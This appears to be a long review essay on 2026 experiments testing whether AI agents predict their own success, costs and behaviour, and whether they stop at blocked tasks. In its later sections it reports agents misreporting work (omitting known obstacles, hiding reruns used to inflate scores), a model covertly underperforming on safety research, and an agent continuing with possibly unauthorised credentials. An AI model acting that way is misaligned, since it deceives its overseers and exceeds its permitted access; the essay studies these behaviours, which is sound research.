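Stronger models have since replaced all those that Barkan and Kaddour and their colleagues tested. Some of the newest have been tested on a related task, judging whether finished work is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review code that the same ten models had written. Each reviewer saw 1,090 pairs of solutions, with each pair containing a correct and a wrong solution to the same request, both written by one model. The reviewer judged each solution separately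 and could write and run its own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | AUROC of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.51 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong code rejected and the share of correct code accepted. GPT-6 Astra rejected far more wrong code than Claude Fable 5, but only because it rejected more of both correct and wrong code.

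Most of the reviewers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions than of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. The three GPT models each accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of others'.

The sample contains only wrong solutions that the models had already submitted as finished, so it excludes any mistakes they caught before submitting. The figures therefore do not mean that the models miss most of their mistakes.

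The pairs also make the test harder, because an agent cannot do well on them merely by knowing which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes this knowledge from foresight, whereas an AUROC calculated over a mixture of tasks does not. For example, an agent that knew only that payment faults are harder to fix than display faults would score above 0.5 on a mixture of the two, but exactly 0.5 on pairs of solutions to the same request.

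Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then rate the quality of their own work from 0 to 100, rather than estimate their probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves on average about 20 points higher than their scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, and sometimes gave a rating in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50.

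Claude Opus 5 usually rated its work too low, typically by more than 10 points. Its work averaged 96.8%, which left almost no room to overrate it, so the low ratings may not reflect a general tendency to underrate itself. When it and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, both gave themselves around 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

### Who makes the estimate and whether it guides action

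These experiments differ in who makes the estimate, what that agent can see, and whether anything depends on the answer.

| Experiment | Who makes the estimate | What it can see | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | The model that would do the task | The task and its earlier results | Accept or decline |
| Barkan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | The working agent | Its own work so far | None |
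| Kaddour and colleagues | A second agent built on the same model | The code, and later the work or the patch | None |
| Suvarna and colleagues | The model that would do the task | The task description | None |
| Xuan and colleagues | The model that answers | Its own reasoning and tool results | None |
| Cuadron and Gupta | A reviewer, sometimes the same model as the author | The finished code and its own tests | None |

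Asking a second agent to estimate the chance of success avoids disturbing the agent doing the task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also uses a separate probe, whose answers never reach the working agent. But this design can't measure how confident the working agent was. When the second agent gives an 82% chance of success to a patch that fails, the working agent may have had doubts that didn't appear in the patch.

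Only the contracts experiment links an estimate to a choice, and in it the model wrote the estimate and then the choice in the same reply. The two could agree because the estimate guided the choice, or because the model wrote a choice to match the number it had just given. A stricter test would change the model's confidence while keeping the task the same, and check whether its choices changed.

An agent's internal activity may also contain information about its chances of success that its output doesn't reveal. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple predictors on the internal activity of three models while the models worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictors predicted success better than measures based on the models' output did. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to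 the much larger models that companies use as agents. It also doesn't show whether the models use this information.

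## Experiments on whether agents can predict and limit what they spend

An agent that predicts it will succeed at a job still needs to predict whether the job will fit its budget. Experiments suggest that agents predict their spending poorly. An owner can instead forecast the spending with a separate program, or set a limit that the agent cannot exceed.

### How much the cost of a task varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all ran in the same harness. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Most were input tokens, because the model rereads the whole history of the job, including files and test results, at every step.

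Bai and colleagues give three figures for how much token use varies, and each measures something different:

- Two runs of the same task differed by a factor of up to 30. This is the extreme case.
- When one model repeated a task, its most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, on average. This is the typical case.
- The most expensive task took about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. This is a difference between tasks, after averaging over runs.

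Human judgements of difficulty are only a rough guide to how many tokens a task will use. About 7% of the tasks that experts thought would take a developer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they thought would take over an hour.

Expensive runs were not more likely to be right. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents kept viewing and editing the same files. High spending is therefore not a sign of progress, but this doesn't prove that a bigger budget is useless, because a run that goes wrong early may cost more as a result.

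The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than 0.5 million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. An agent that recognised when it could not solve a task could have saved many of these tokens.

### Predicting the cost before starting

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to estimate how many tokens it would need. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests first, but could not start on a fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Those predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation in use (0.39 squared). Correlations rose with each newer Claude Sonnet model, so today's models may do better.

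All eight models tended to underestimate their token use, as people do when planning their own projects. The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.3 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. When Bai and colleagues removed the example, only two models still followed the instructions reliably. Those two underestimated by more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

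An owner can correct a consistent underestimate by rescaling the predictions, as with overconfidence, but rescaling can't fix a weak correlation between predicted and actual spending. Some error is unavoidable because the same agent can spend twice as much on a second attempt at the same task.

Estimating can also use many tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the estimate as on the task.

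### Estimating again at every turn

An agent learns more about a job as it works, so its later estimates could be better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for two kinds of budget. An internal budget covers the tokens the model uses. An external budget covers the resources its actions commit, such as money, time or storage space. The web shop's agent uses its internal budget when it reads code and its external budget when it issues refunds.

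Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs, then replayed each record up to a given turn. They told the same model how much it had used so far and asked it to give a range for how much more it would use or answer "impossible". They repeated this for every turn except the last, though on SWE-bench they used only a sample of turns. Because the estimates were made after the runs had ended, they didn't use up the agent's budget or influence its work.

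The experiments tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, a set of questions that require searching; SWE-bench; and a simulated warehouse business based on real sales data. In the warehouse simulation, the agent had to reach a cash target within limits on spending, time and storage.

For successful runs, a predicted range scored zero if it did not contain the number of tokens the run went on to use. Otherwise, it scored 1 minus the ratio of its width to that number, with a minimum of zero.

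| Estimate | Contains 1,000? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,200 | Yes | 1 − 300/1,000 | 0.7 |
| 600 to 1,400 | Yes | 1 − 800/1,000 | 0.2 |
| 700 to 950 | No | | 0 |
| "Impossible" | | | 0 |

Unlike the Brier score, this score can penalise an agent for reporting its uncertainty honestly. Suppose an agent needs between 500 and 1,500 more tokens to finish a task, with every amount in that range equally likely. Predicting 500 to 1,500 is always right but scores 0.09 on average, while predicting 1,000 to 1,500 is wrong half the time and scores 0.30 on average.

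The models' ranges contained the true cost between 0% and about 50% of the time, depending on the model and environment. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompts asked for tight ranges without specifying how often they should contain the true cost. The models guessed too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment, which is clearer evidence of a bias.

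Models that were better at a task were not reliably better at estimating its cost. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 Instant ranked fourth of five at solving the tasks but first at giving ranges that contained the true cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and estimation, but they apply this figure to the ranges in one place and to predictions of whether the task could still succeed in another. Their published results for the 15 combinations with a success rate imply a correlation of about 0.45 for both measures. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to strong.

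The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

### Stopping when the agent sees no way to finish

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

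| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms, as a share of estimates in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This drop measures the harm better than the false-alarm rate does, because a single false alarm ends a run, and a long run has many chances to produce one.

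Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 40 of them fail. Cutting 64% of the tokens used in the failed runs saves about $51. If the rule also loses 4.2 successes, it saves money overall only when a success is worth less than about $12. If a repair is worth $100 to the web shop, the harness should ask the engineer before abandoning the run.

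These savings do not account for the tokens used to make the estimates. They were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on Search-R1, where runs were short. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues deliberately made half the targets unreachable, which may have made some failures easier to spot than in ordinary work.

Training improved predictions of whether a model could finish a task more than it improved the predicted ranges. On Sokoban, a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it trained on correct answers. Its ranges contained the amount it actually used 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further reinforcement learning. The reward may have partly limited this improvement, because it used the same formula as the score and so favoured narrow ranges. Training on much wider ranges raised the figure above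 90%, but the ranges were then too imprecise to be much use. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different task, the models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original one.

### A separate forecaster

A separate program can forecast what an agent will spend. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained one on records of completed runs. It uses decision trees instead of a language model, and its forecasts add about 33 milliseconds to a typical coding run.

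The program accounts for the agent rereading earlier text on every call, which means that a small mistake late in a long job can add many tokens. If an agent's first call reads L tokens and the run takes n calls, the total is nL + b, where b covers what the agent writes and the rereading of anything added later. In one run, a model answered a question about a long document in its first call, after using about 131,000 tokens. It then failed to save the answer because the file already existed, and took five more calls to replace the file and check the result. The total was 6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens.

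Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs by six models on four sets of tasks. Each time, they compared it with the best of four rival methods, one of which was the agent's own estimate. Before a run began, TokenCast's error was on average 2.2% larger than the best rival's. During the run, its error in predicting how many more tokens the agent would use was 27.8% smaller. The table shows the average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where a run used about 476,000 tokens on average.

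| Source of the forecast | Error before the run | Error in the remaining cost during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |
| The agent's own estimate | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
| TokenCast | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |

While the agent was working, its own estimate was barely more accurate than the median of past runs, which doesn't depend on the task or how the run is going.

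The agent was also overconfident in its estimates. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. At the start of a run, the agent's ranges contained it 53% of the time, compared with 82% for TokenCast's. Part of that gap arose because they recalibrated TokenCast's ranges using errors on other tasks, but not the agent's ranges.

On types of task missing from its training data, TokenCast's error in predicting the remaining cost was 47% larger than the agent's. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's. An owner with no records of similar tasks may therefore do better with the agent's estimate.

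Ouyang and colleagues then replayed 288 coding runs under seven different budgets. A fixed cap stopped a run when the budget ran out. The two forecasting methods stopped it earlier if the tokens already used plus those predicted for the rest of the run exceeded the budget. The table averages the results over the seven budgets.

| Method | Runs that reached their recorded end | Tokens spent on the work | Tokens spent on forecasts | Total tokens |
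|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 59.9% | 215,000 | 0 | 215,000 |
| TokenCast | 59.9% | 173,000 | 0 | 173,000 |
| The agent's own estimates | 44.1% | 134,000 | 166,000 | 300,000 |

TokenCast saved tokens by stopping early on runs that the cap would have cut off anyway. Using the agent's own estimates, fewer runs finished than with the plain cap, and the total number of tokens used was higher. Asking the agent for estimates less often would have reduced that total. The replay counted a run as finished even if its answer was wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct solutions each method would have lost.

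A harness can also avoid forecasting by reacting to what each step has already cost. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, did this for searches in which a model repeatedly improves a program. They proved that ignoring cost can waste most of a budget. Suppose ten lines of search bring equal gains per step, but nine cost ten times as much per step as the tenth. With a large budget, a method that ignores cost can get as little as 20% of the best possible result. Their method divides each step's gain by a factor that grows with the step's cost. In 13 of 16 tests, it matched the best rival's final result with at most half the budget. The method accounts for what computation costs, but an agent must also judge correctly what it gains, and in these searches an automatic evaluator did that.

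### Limits enforced from outside the agent

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with no spending limit in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. Even a crude spending cap would have prevented most of that loss, however badly the agents judged their own progress.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that sets out its resource limits, deadline, permitted tools, success criteria and stopping conditions. Software outside the agent adds up the agent's resource use after each action and halts the agent once it reaches a limit. An agent that delegates work must divide its own allowance among its helpers, so adding agents doesn't increase the total.

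In the main test, one agent wrote programs and another reviewed them, on 70 problems. Under contract, the pair had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the prompts showed how much they had left. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop (p = 0.13), but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

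The token limit itself cannot explain the saving, because the variance that Ye and Tan report is too small for any of the contracted runs to have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the prompts, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

In another test, the token limit did stop an agent, but only after it had used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000. Ye and Tan explain that the software can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not interrupt the current one.

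### What a hard limit can guarantee

A harness can keep an agent within its budget by calculating the most that each call could cost before sending it. The harness already knows the length of the input, and it can cap the length of the output. Suppose the coding agent has spent $19.60 of its $20. The next call would read 130,000 tokens at $3 per million and could write up to 8,000 at $15 per million, so it could cost at most $0.39 + $0.12 = $0.51. That could take the total to $20.11, so the harness refuses the call. This method keeps spending within the budget even if the agent's own estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

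*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) warns that a badly chosen spending cap can stop runs before they reach a solution, and that people may then blame the model for the failure. Removing the cap doesn't always help. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their abilities into cheap programs, and 21 of 60 runs exhausted their budget. Without the cut-off, some of these improved substantially, but the total number of runs that performed worse than the underlying model only fell from 48 to 47.

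A spending cap based on the agent's estimate will usually be too low, because agents underestimate their costs. Past costs are a better basis where records exist. The harness also needs a safe way to stop the agent, since one that runs out of money halfway through issuing refunds may leave the accounts worse off than before.

A token limit controls only the internal budget. A warehouse agent could order $100,000 of stock in a single call that uses few tokens, so the owner needs a separate limit on the purchasing account.

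Some of the most harmful actions use almost none of the budget by either measure. One short command could delete the web shop's payment records while nearly all of the $20 was still unspent. Any budget large enough for the agent to do its work would also allow that command, so the owner has to withhold permission to delete the records. Ye and Tan's contracts do this with a list of permitted tools, which can bar an agent assigned to analyse data from using payment systems, even when it could technically reach them.

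## Experiments on whether agents act on the limits they recognise

A spending cap or a withheld permission protects only against dangers the owner foresaw. Against other dangers, the agent has to notice the problem itself and stop. It may notice and carry on. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, an agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. Several experiments published in 2026 measure how often agents carry on like this and whether they report the obstacles they meet.

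### Tasks that an agent should abandon

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, researchers at Salesforce took tasks that an agent could complete and altered them so that nobody could complete them as requested. For example, one altered task asks for eleven records when only five exist. The agent should report that this is impossible, but should still do the work in the unaltered version. Testing both versions matters because an agent that refused every task would look perfect if it were tested only on the altered ones.

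The researchers made three types of blocked task:

- An infeasible task lacks something it needs. A customer wants to exchange an item that is not in the order.
- An ambiguous task has requirements that conflict or leave the right result unclear. A customer wants to modify an item but keep the order cancellable.
- A trap looks ordinary until the agent starts work. The agent opens an order and finds that it belongs to someone else.

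This experiment tests whether an agent can judge if a task can be done at all, whereas most experiments on predicted success are about whether a particular agent can do it. An agent could therefore judge every task correctly and still fail many feasible ones. The agent, built on GPT-5.5, worked on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on customer service for a simulated shop. The researchers scored each blocked task in four steps.

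| Step | Requirement | In the example of the eleven records |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the blocker | The agent notes that only five records existed |
| M1 | Fabricate nothing | It does not invent the other six |
| M2 | Formally abandon the task | It writes a file declaring the task infeasible |
| M3 | Give the correct reason | The file explains that the other records never existed |

To meet the strict standard, the agent must complete all four steps and must itself take the action that earns the credit. On 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent identified the blocker in 54 but met the strict standard in only 26. It had identified the blocker in 28 of its 38 failures.

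In some of the 28 cases, the agent may have stopped working but given the wrong reason. The check for M0 looks for predetermined cues in the run's log, so an agent might get credit for mentioning the missing records without concluding that they made the task impossible. The size of the gap is also uncertain. In a separate baseline run on the same 64 tasks, the agent identified 43 blockers and met the strict standard on 29, a gap of 14 instead of 28.

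### Abstentions written by the harness

The rule about who takes the action prevents an agent from receiving credit when the harness abandons a task on its behalf. In one condition, the researchers let the harness inspect the environment and write the file itself. The harness produced valid files for 53 of the 64 tasks, and without the rule the agent would have received credit for all of them.

An owner who only wants the work to stop may be satisfied with such a harness. But it can only catch blockers it was programmed to detect, and we can't predict from its record what the agent will do about the others.

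### Searching for a better harness

The researchers then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. They ran two automated searches that edited the harness's prompts, checks and stopping rules. In each of eight rounds, a search tried three new versions and kept a version only if it beat the best so far. One search rewarded only meeting the strict standard on blocked tasks, and the other also rewarded completing feasible ones. The table shows results before and after each search. Neither search used the new tasks to choose a harness.

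| Tasks | Rewarding abstention only | Rewarding both |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench search tasks, blocked | 29 → 60 of 64 | 34 → 49 of 64 |
| Terminal-Bench search tasks, feasible | | 24 → 31 of 43 |
| Retail search tasks, blocked | 27 → 39 of 64 | 26 → 33 of 64 |
| Retail search tasks, feasible | | 26 → 40 of 64 |
| New retail tasks, blocked | 8 → 8 of 32 | 10 of 32 after the search |
| New retail tasks, feasible | 19 → 9 of 32 | 19 of 32 after the search |

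The large gains were on the tasks the search had used to pick the harness. On new retail tasks, rewarding abstention alone brought no improvement on blocked tasks and cut completed feasible tasks by more than half. Rewarding both avoided that loss, but its two extra successes on blocked tasks could easily be chance. The researchers have no full results for the chosen harnesses on new blocked Terminal-Bench tasks.

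The fall from 19 to 9 occurred because the agent failed more often on the feasible tasks it attempted. It did not wrongly abandon any of the 32 feasible tasks, so an owner who monitored only the refusal rate would have missed the decline.

The researchers also asked the agent, outside the scored runs, how likely each new retail task was to be feasible. Under the harness chosen for abstention alone, the AUROC of these answers rose from 0.63 to 0.86, while the strict score stayed at 8 of 32. The agent became much better at distinguishing blocked tasks from feasible ones when asked, but its handling of the blocked tasks did not improve.

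Traps were the hardest for the agent, which passed none of the 11 new retail traps under any of the three harnesses tested, even by a looser standard that ignored the reason given. This is worrying for long jobs, where many blockers appear only after work begins.

Most of these results come from one run per task. GPT-5.5 was both the agent and the editor of the harness. In the retail tests, it also simulated the customer and judged whether the agent had identified the blocker and given the right reason. A judge built on the same model may share the agent's misunderstandings, although ordinary code checked the actions. Because the researchers planted the blockers, the results don't show how often agents meet such problems in practice.

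### Deciding whether a tool is needed

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) compares models' judgement and action on a more routine decision, whether to use outside tools. Its benchmark has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 need tools, 398 need none and 368 need them for only some parts. In one test, the 18 models listed the tools they would need without doing the task. In the other, they did the task and could use tools freely.

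The score for each task is the number of tools that are both needed and chosen, divided by the number that are needed, chosen or both. If someone asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, the agent needs only the weather tool. If it also looks up the capital, it scores 1/2. When a task needs no tools, choosing none scores 1 and choosing any scores 0. Here are the average scores for five of the models.

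| Model | Tools needed: judgement | Tools needed: action | No tools needed: judgement | No tools needed: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 81% | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 94% | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98% | 96% | 45% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 86% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 84% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 judged correctly that it needed no tool on 68% of the tasks in the third group of scores, but went without tools on only 33%. On at least 35% of these tasks, it used a tool despite judging in the other test that it needed none. GPT-4o did the opposite, naming unneeded tools more often than it used them. Its 99% for judgement on tasks that do need tools is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, since a model that always asks for tools would also score well on those tasks.

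An unnecessary search usually does little harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used tools on about 86% of the tasks that needed none and still completed 96% of them correctly. A model might reasonably use a tool as a quick check on an answer it already knows. The benchmark also applies the same label for whether a task needs a tool to every model, though a weaker model may need help with a translation that a stronger one can do alone. GPT-5's lead should be treated with some caution because Li and colleagues used a GPT-5 agent's runs to filter the tasks.

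### Reporting obstacles and results

An agent that continues despite an obstacle can still limit the harm by telling its owner about the obstacle. If the coding agent cannot open one of the payment logs, the engineer needs to know that the agent's list of overcharged customers is incomplete.

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Their system card rates both about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the omissions became more frequent in two tests and gives a missing file as an example. OpenAI has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that reduce the omissions, and it is still investigating the behaviour.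 On some safety research, GPT-6 Astra had made the opposite error, reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to OpenAI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

Agents may also leave out the weaknesses of their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for improving an already-trained model. The target was to match a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

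Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Both recognised in their work records that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents also barely acknowledged the existing work their methods drew on. Owen and Bye cannot tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, an owner who read only the write-ups would have been misled about facts the agents had recorded during the work.

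An agent may also disclose a problem without changing course. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two agents that spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents' own automated reviews raised many of the problems that the papers' human authors later found. The agents added caveats to their findings but continued in unpromising directions, and the human authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and the human reviewers knew that the work came from AI.

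### Why agents act on their odds in bets but not during work

These findings seem to conflict with the work-contract experiment, in which models accepted or declined jobs almost exactly as their stated chances of success implied. Some of the conflict comes from the scoring. Barkan and colleagues' consistency test allowed for inflated estimates, whereas the Salesforce researchers required the agent to stop in a set way and for the right reason, so an agent could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

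The situations also differ, because a contract forces the model to choose straight after giving its estimate, while an agent at work continues by default and may never consider stopping. However, prompting an agent to think about feasibility is not enough. The retail harness required a visible assessment of feasibility from the start, and the agent still met the strict standard on fewer than half the blocked tasks. When the researchers asked the agent at the end of a run to reconsider, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about retail tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where they measured the agent's actions, the same request corrected none of the runs in which it had failed to abandon a blocked task.

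Contracts also penalise failure, whereas most tasks only specify a result. Instructions have some influence, since the added instructions in Codex reduced omissions. They can also encourage an agent to continue. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to stop and ask when it is blocked. An agent that follows this advice will rightly continue past some of the ambiguities it notices.

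Alternatively, the agent may notice a blocker but still expect to get around it. This expectation is often sensible, because capable agents overcome many obstacles. When it is wrong, the agent is acting on a mistaken judgement. Finally, a long record of steps towards finishing may make an agent less likely to change course. The poor results on traps fit this explanation, but traps may also be harder to recognise.

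Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the same blocked task at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never has to choose | When the blocker appears, require some agents to write "continue" or "stop" | More agents stop, though their stated odds are the same |
| Failure has no stated price | Tell some agents the penalty for a false report of completion | More agents stop as the penalty rises |
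| The agent expects to get around the blocker | Copy the run at that point and ask the copy for the odds of a proper completion | The agents that continue are the ones whose copies give high odds |
| Earlier work makes stopping less likely | Reveal the same blocker early in some runs and late in others | Fewer agents stop when it appears late, though just as many identify it |

The third experiment uses a copy of the agent to avoid disturbing the working one. The results would matter to owners, since a harness can easily make an agent choose between continuing and stopping, but that won't help if the agent wrongly believes it can still succeed.

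Researchers would need to run each task several times. If they ran 64 tasks once under each of two conditions, and the agents' true stopping rate was 50% in both, the measured rates could still differ by up to about 17 percentage points by chance.

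## Experiments on whether agents know their own behaviour and keep to their goals

If an agent could foresee that it would carry on past an obstacle, it could warn its owner before starting. That would require it to predict its own behaviour as well as its chance of success. Researchers have tested such predictions mostly on very short answers. They have also observed much longer runs to see whether agents keep to their goals, but have rarely checked whether the agents were aware of their own behaviour.

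### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, they asked a model whether it would continue a number sequence with an odd or even number, what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked it the original question in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

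Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On sets of questions left out of training, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B.

If a model learns all of this from the examples, another model should learn it equally well. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

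| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so extra examples did not close the gap. For GPT-3.5, the advantage from predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

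In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any examples of predictions about its new behaviour. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, so its self-model had only partly kept up with the change.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts a property of its answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off the property. This would explain why the method fails on longer tasks, such as predicting the main character's name in a story the model would write. The training also brought no consistent improvement on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks. An agent's decision to edit a failing test may come after dozens of steps, so predicting it is more like predicting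 a detail of the story than predicting a property of a number.

### Whether models have inside information

Later studies disagree about whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not learn. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers used models' explanations of their answers to predict the models' behaviour. A model's own explanations improved the predictions more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones.

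*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) set a stricter standard, under which a model shows inside information about itself only if it predicts itself better than another model with nearly identical knowledge can. Tests of grammar and word prediction on 21 open models found no evidence of such an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison by Binder and colleagues on two small models, using claims about how each would behave. Training made their predictions much better, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour just as well as the other model did.

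*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. A model is better at predicting itself because the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts. This does not require the model to observe its own processing, and a near-copy would have most of those concepts too.

An owner may not need to settle this dispute. If an outsider can predict an agent as well as the agent can predict itself, the owner can train a separate model on the agent's past runs, much as a separate program can forecast the agent's costs. Inside information would matter most for new kinds of work, where there are no past runs to learn from.

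Models' general descriptions of themselves look less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether such descriptions predict behaviour across contexts and concluded that they are generic. More capable models did no better. Models' explanations can also omit what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

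### Two games that avoid self-report

A model can describe itself convincingly by repeating what people have written about language models. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore scored models' choices in two games rather than their descriptions of themselves.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's results on 50 questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The game isolates the use of confidence, because the model only has to judge whether it would be right. Ackerman tested 17 models and controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and subject. Whether a model kept a question then correlated at most 0.3 with whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. It correlated more strongly, up to almost 0.5, with how certain the model had been in that test.

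Models often relied on misleading signs instead. Several passed on questions with numerical answers more often than on other questions, even though they were better than average at the numerical ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the earlier answer had been lost. A model that changes 20% of its answers in that version and 60% when told to change them has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points,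 so it scores 0.5. The best models scored about that.

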